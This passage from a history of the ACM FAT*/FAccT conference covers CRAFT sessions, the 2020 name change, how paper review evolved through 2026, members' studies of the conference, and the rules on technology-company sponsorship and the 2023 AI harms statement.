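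The talks were short partly because of what hongsupshin liked. Seeta Peña Gangadharan and Seda Gürses, two of the three programme chairs, wrote on the CRAFT website that the organizers had "squeezed the schedule further" to make time for it. CRAFT took up four and a half hours, with no papers presented during that time. Dividing those hours among the 69 papers would have given each nearly four more minutes. The organizers could also have made the talks longer by running paper sessions in parallel, but then the lawyers and the computer scientists would probably have gone to different rooms.

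hongsupshin also found the discussion at the town hall far too short. The booklet had set aside 15 minutes for organizational matters and an hour for trends and blind spots in the research, so presentations probably used up much of that hour. No reply from the general chairs to either complaint seems to be public, and neither does an official attendance figure. Gangadharan and Gürses mention "600-plus attendees", compared with more than 500 in Atlanta. At that size, CRAFT could not fit everyone who was interested. On Wednesday at three o'clock, seven of the eight sessions had limits on numbers, which ACM FAT* had set at 270 places in all, and many CRAFT sessions were oversubscribed.

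CRAFT's own chairs were its harshest critics. Only two of the 52 proposals came from computer scientists in the field, although 12 of the 43 reviewers had a background in computer science or engineering. The people whose work CRAFT was meant to question had largely stayed away from organizing it, perhaps because a workshop does less for a career than a paper. Few groups that work directly with marginalized communities took part either. People from these groups had to apply for financial support individually, which the chairs thought made attending feel like a privilege. The chairs also worried that sponsors could take credit for a "palatable form of diversity", and that company researchers were leading the sessions on red lines. Gangadharan and Gürses asked whether CRAFT should continue, or whether the conference should build CRAFT's aims into the main call for papers.

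## From FAT* to FAccT and what later conferences kept (2020 to 2026)

The Barcelona conference was called FAT*, but its governing documents already used the name FAccT. The organizers had announced in Atlanta in January 2019 that the name would change, as Veale reminded authors when circulating the call for papers. In June 2019 Ganesh still expected to hear the new name soon. The new name entered the by-laws and the Strategic Plan on 25 January 2020, two days before the Barcelona conference opened. On its website, FAccT dates the change to "immediately following the 2020 conference", and hongsupshin was using the new name by 1 March. In August FAccT (2020) invited papers for the next conference as "ACM FAccT (formerly ACM FAT*)". The Barcelona proceedings, whose six editors included both general chairs, kept the old name. The 2021 volume was the first to use the new one, according to dblp's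 *ACM Conference on Fairness, Accountability and Transparency (FAccT)*.

Amending the ACM FAccT by-laws normally takes a two-thirds majority in the Steering Committee, with at least half of its members voting. The by-laws made an exception for the name change, allowing the Executive Committee to amend them once, in 2019 or 2020, for this purpose only. The clause mentions a "name-change decision" but not who would make it. The by-laws also state that the general chairs of the coming conference consult with the Executive Committee but do not belong to it, so Castillo probably had no vote on the amendment. No source mentions the general chairs taking part in choosing the name.

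According to the ACM FAccT FAQ, the conference changed its name "to support greater inclusion", after a year of work that included community input and "an extensive auditing phase". The organizers did not explain there whom the old name had put off or what they had audited.

### From five tracks to six focus areas

The 2021 conference took place online, and its organizers replaced Barcelona's five tracks with ten areas of interest. Authors could select several areas for one paper, so a lawyer and a computer scientist writing together no longer had to choose one field. The 2021 organizers also accepted position papers, which the Barcelona organizers had excluded, and asked for more work on racism and marginalized groups. Later organizers cut the ten areas to six "focus areas". The table matches the tracks with the areas closest in subject.

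| Track in 2020 | Closest areas in 2021 | Closest focus areas in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Computer Science | Algorithm development; data and algorithm evaluation; applications; human factors; privacy and security | Evaluations and evaluation practices; experiences and interactions; system development and deployment |
| Law | Law and policy | Law and policy |
| Social Sciences and Humanities | Humanistic theory and critique; social and organizational processes | Normative foundations and implications; power and practice |
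| Practice and Experience | Community-based approaches, in part | None of its own |
| Education | Education | None |

Later conferences still listed law and the humanities as subject areas, but no longer gave them their own chairs and reviewers. The areas at these conferences are only labels that help the program chairs match a paper with people from one large pool.

The cross-disciplinary review seems to have ended with the Barcelona conference, since the 2021 call has no separate stage for it. FAccT's reviewer guide for that year still mentions "cross-disciplinary reviews", but the phrase may be left over from Barcelona, because the guide also kept other parts of that procedure, such as the seven-point scale and the shepherds.

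Authors also lost some of their right to reply to reviews. For the Barcelona conference they had a week to respond, but in 2021 they could respond only if they found "extraordinary errors or equity concerns", and in no more than 500 words. According to ACM FAccT, the organizers introduced a 48-hour rebuttal period in 2024 and extended it to six days in 2025.

The 2025 program chairs, who came from computer science, philosophy and law, made the Strategic Plan's "big tent" their main goal. FAccT (2024) announced a longer list of subjects and published the review forms and the guides for authors, reviewers and area chairs, so that authors who also reviewed would have no advantage over those who did not. The guides also gave better instructions to people from fields where this kind of conference reviewing is uncommon. The Barcelona conference had given such people reviewers from their own discipline.

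The largest change since then came in 2026, when authors could revise a paper and have the same reviewers read it again, a procedure many social scientists know from journals. FAccT (2026) received 985 papers, more than three times as many as the Barcelona conference, and sent 933 of them to three reviewers each. The area chairs accepted 109 after the first round and invited revisions of another 304, due in about three and a half weeks. Of the revised papers, 216 were accepted, bringing the total to 325 and the acceptance rate to 33%. Some authors were frustrated to be rejected after making every requested change. The program chairs recommended telling future authors that the requested changes are necessary but do not guarantee acceptance.

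Given these numbers, the fourth reader from another discipline seems unlikely to return. In 2026, one extra review for each of the 413 papers that survived the first round would have added to the nearly 2,800 reviews the chairs already needed, and they had fewer reviewers than the year before. No organizer seems to have given workload as the reason for dropping the stage, and it would have been a weaker reason in 2021.

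The effect of the changes on the balance of disciplines is less clear. Of the papers accepted in 2026, 115 had evaluation as their primary focus area and 30, or 9%, had law and policy. Laufer and colleagues found a similar share for law, 9.9%, in 2018 to 2021. The two figures are not directly comparable, because Laufer and colleagues could give a paper several disciplinary labels, but they provide no evidence that law's share has grown.

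Later conferences also kept the option to publish only an abstract, meant mainly for authors who need to publish in journals. The share of papers published this way fell from 17% at the first four conferences (38 of 224) to 5% in 2025 (11 of 218). A smaller share of authors may now come from fields that depend on journals, or more authors in those fields may be content with conference proceedings.

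In 2026 reviewers also had to deal with authors they suspected of using language models without disclosing it. ACM's rules at the submission deadline allowed the models for tasks such as correcting grammar, with attribution, but not for writing text. The program chairs asked their successors for a systematic policy and more time. The 2027 call keeps the six areas and the revision round but allows 20 weeks from submission to final decision, up from 13 in 2026. Every author must now sign up to review.

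### CRAFT after its first year

CRAFT continued, although its first chairs had doubted whether it should. For ACM FAccT's online sessions in 2021, two people again reviewed each proposal. Session organizers could request money for speakers' fees, which partly addressed the first chairs' complaint that outside groups had received little support. The suggested questions included how computer scientists could help draw "red lines" and how to work with people affected by a technology without exploiting them.

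By 2025 FAccT was calling CRAFT "a dedicated track", and that year's sessions included one on young people's own research into AI. For Montréal in 2026, FAccT particularly invited proposals from Indigenous peoples in Canada and from communities around the city. Proposers needed no institutional affiliation or conference experience, and people working with local communities could get travel support or free registration if funds allowed. The suggested formats included site visits and games. According to FAccT, one accepted session was about a game on the future of health data for more than a billion people.

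The 2026 CRAFT chairs chose the sessions in consultation with the organizing committee, considering how good each proposal was and how the proposals would work together. This gave them more freedom to bring in unfamiliar groups than two separate scores would have, but also made the result depend more on four people's judgement. Later organizers also brought some of CRAFT's aims into the main call for papers, the alternative that Gangadharan and Gürses had raised. FAccT's 2026 call lists "resistance, refusal, and contestation of computational systems" among its topics.

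### Members study their own conference

Laufer and colleagues produced the most detailed account of the early conferences. They labelled the papers by hand, used software to find recurring topics, and traced which papers cited each other. They concluded that machine learning and quantitative work on fairness had displaced discussion of policy and governance. Three of the five researchers had long been involved in the field, and they disclosed that they began the study convinced that the conference needed more diverse topics and politics. Someone with other views might have grouped the papers differently, but could check the labels against the papers.

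Their survey is weaker evidence. Only 60 people replied, 6.5% of the authors, reviewers and organizers whom the researchers had found in public lists. Some complained about the quality of reviewing, a lack of inclusiveness and close ties to industry. Even if the 60 had been a random sample, a result of 50% could have been off by about 12 percentage points in either direction, and they were not random, because people with a grievance or a strong attachment to the conference were probably more likely to answer. None of the respondents described their politics as conservative or libertarian. The lists also left out people whose papers had been rejected, who might have had the most to say about reviewing. The survey therefore establishes that some members had these complaints, but cannot show how common they were.

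A later study, *Taking Stock at FAccT* (Dudy, Simson and Long, 2026), began as a CRAFT session in Athens in June 2025. Participants wrote statements about the conference and voted on them through Polis, an online tool that shows where people agree, disagree or are unsure. Dudy and colleagues planned to keep voting open for a week on the conference's Slack channel so people could take part after the session. Participants set much of the agenda, whereas Laufer and colleagues had written their own questions. The session's organizers also wrote a report for the conference's leadership. The method still reaches only people who are already at the conference or on its Slack channel.

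Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh covered far more papers, 942 from FAccT up to July 2025, but compared them with AI safety research and did not survey members. Neither of the newer studies repeated the 2022 survey, so it remains unknown whether the complaints about reviewing and industry have become more or less common.

### Money from technology companies

Companies had helped fund the conference from the start. FAccT (2018) lists Google and Facebook Research among the funders of the New York meeting, alongside foundations. Wikipedia's *ACM Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency*, in a version from soon after the Barcelona meeting, lists DeepMind among the sponsors. Sponsors had no say in the programme and received only an acknowledgement, perhaps on a sign at the venue. Their employees could review papers, but not those of their colleagues.

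Critics at the 2022 conference thought this was not enough. They saw a contradiction in taking money from the firms behind some of the industry's biggest ethical problems. Defenders of the sponsorship argued that researchers need contact with the people who design the firms' products for their findings to have any effect. The existing rules covered sponsors that tried to influence the programme, but did little about dependence, which can make organizers cautious even when no sponsor asks for anything.

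The committees changed the by-laws twice. From July 2022, members of the Executive Committee had to disclose their employers, funding sources and financial interests. In October 2023, after a vote on sponsorship policy, the Steering Committee's members came under the same requirement. Other changes that month limited the Executive Committee's ties to companies and set new rules for the money:

- Nobody employed by a for-profit company may join the Executive Committee while another member works for one.
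- The sponsorship chairs should aim to keep each sponsor below 20% of the money raised from sponsors.
- The organizers should publish what each sponsor gave and received, and how they spent the conference's money.
- They should name confirmed sponsors early, ideally before people decide whether to register.

Respondents to Laufer and colleagues' survey had asked for more openness about industry, which the published figures would provide. The by-laws do not link the changes to the survey. Ending dependence on companies is harder, because five companies giving 20% each could still supply all the sponsorship money. According to the by-laws, other funders bring much more paperwork. Without sponsors, registration fees would rise. The limit on company employees applies only to the Executive Committee. A Google researcher was one of the four program chairs in 2026, and another is one of the four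 for 2027. One of the four CRAFT chairs in 2026 worked at Meta.

### Castillo on the Executive Committee and the 2023 statement

Castillo was a member of the Executive Committee until 2023, according to their own biography, which doesn't include a starting date. Under the by-laws, the committee invites at least one of each year's chairs to join, and terms have been limited to three years since July 2022. If Castillo joined soon after the Barcelona conference, they served for about three years. The committee makes sure a conference takes place every year, manages the choice of chairs and locations, and hosts the town hall. No source links Castillo to a particular committee decision, and it is unclear whether they were still a member when the sponsorship rules changed in October 2023.

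Castillo was a member of the Executive Committee that June, when the conference met in Chicago and published its Statement on AI Harms and Policy. FAccT lists Castillo among the five people who signed the statement as the Executive Committee. The by-laws call for at least seven members, so either the committee had vacancies or some members did not sign. More than 150 others had signed by the time VentureBeat reported on the statement, and the list later passed 250.

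The signers wrote about harm that AI was already doing, such as "inaccurate or biased algorithms that deny life-saving healthcare" and language models that worsen manipulation and misinformation. They argued that researchers had anticipated such harm and had shown how to "design, audit, or resist" AI systems, and they called on policymakers to make full use of existing tools. They did not mention human extinction or any other speculative risk. VentureBeat contrasted their appeal with two earlier ones, a statement published a few weeks earlier that warned of extinction and a March letter that asked for a six-month pause in training the largest models.

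The signers' position has a practical advantage because a government can require an audit of a healthcare algorithm without first settling what future AI will be able to do. But they named no specific law or method, and their argument is little help with dangers that existing tools cannot detect.

People could sign without dismissing those dangers. One signer worked at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. Another, the former White House science adviser Alondra Nelson, agreed with a policy group that both present harms and "uncertain hazards and risks on the horizon" needed urgent attention.

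The 2026 and 2027 calls for papers still exclude work on "purely hypothetical concerns", in nearly the same words as the 2019 Strategic Plan. They also list "sociotechnical approaches to AI safety" as a topic of interest, along with value alignment and red teaming, in which testers try to make a system misbehave.
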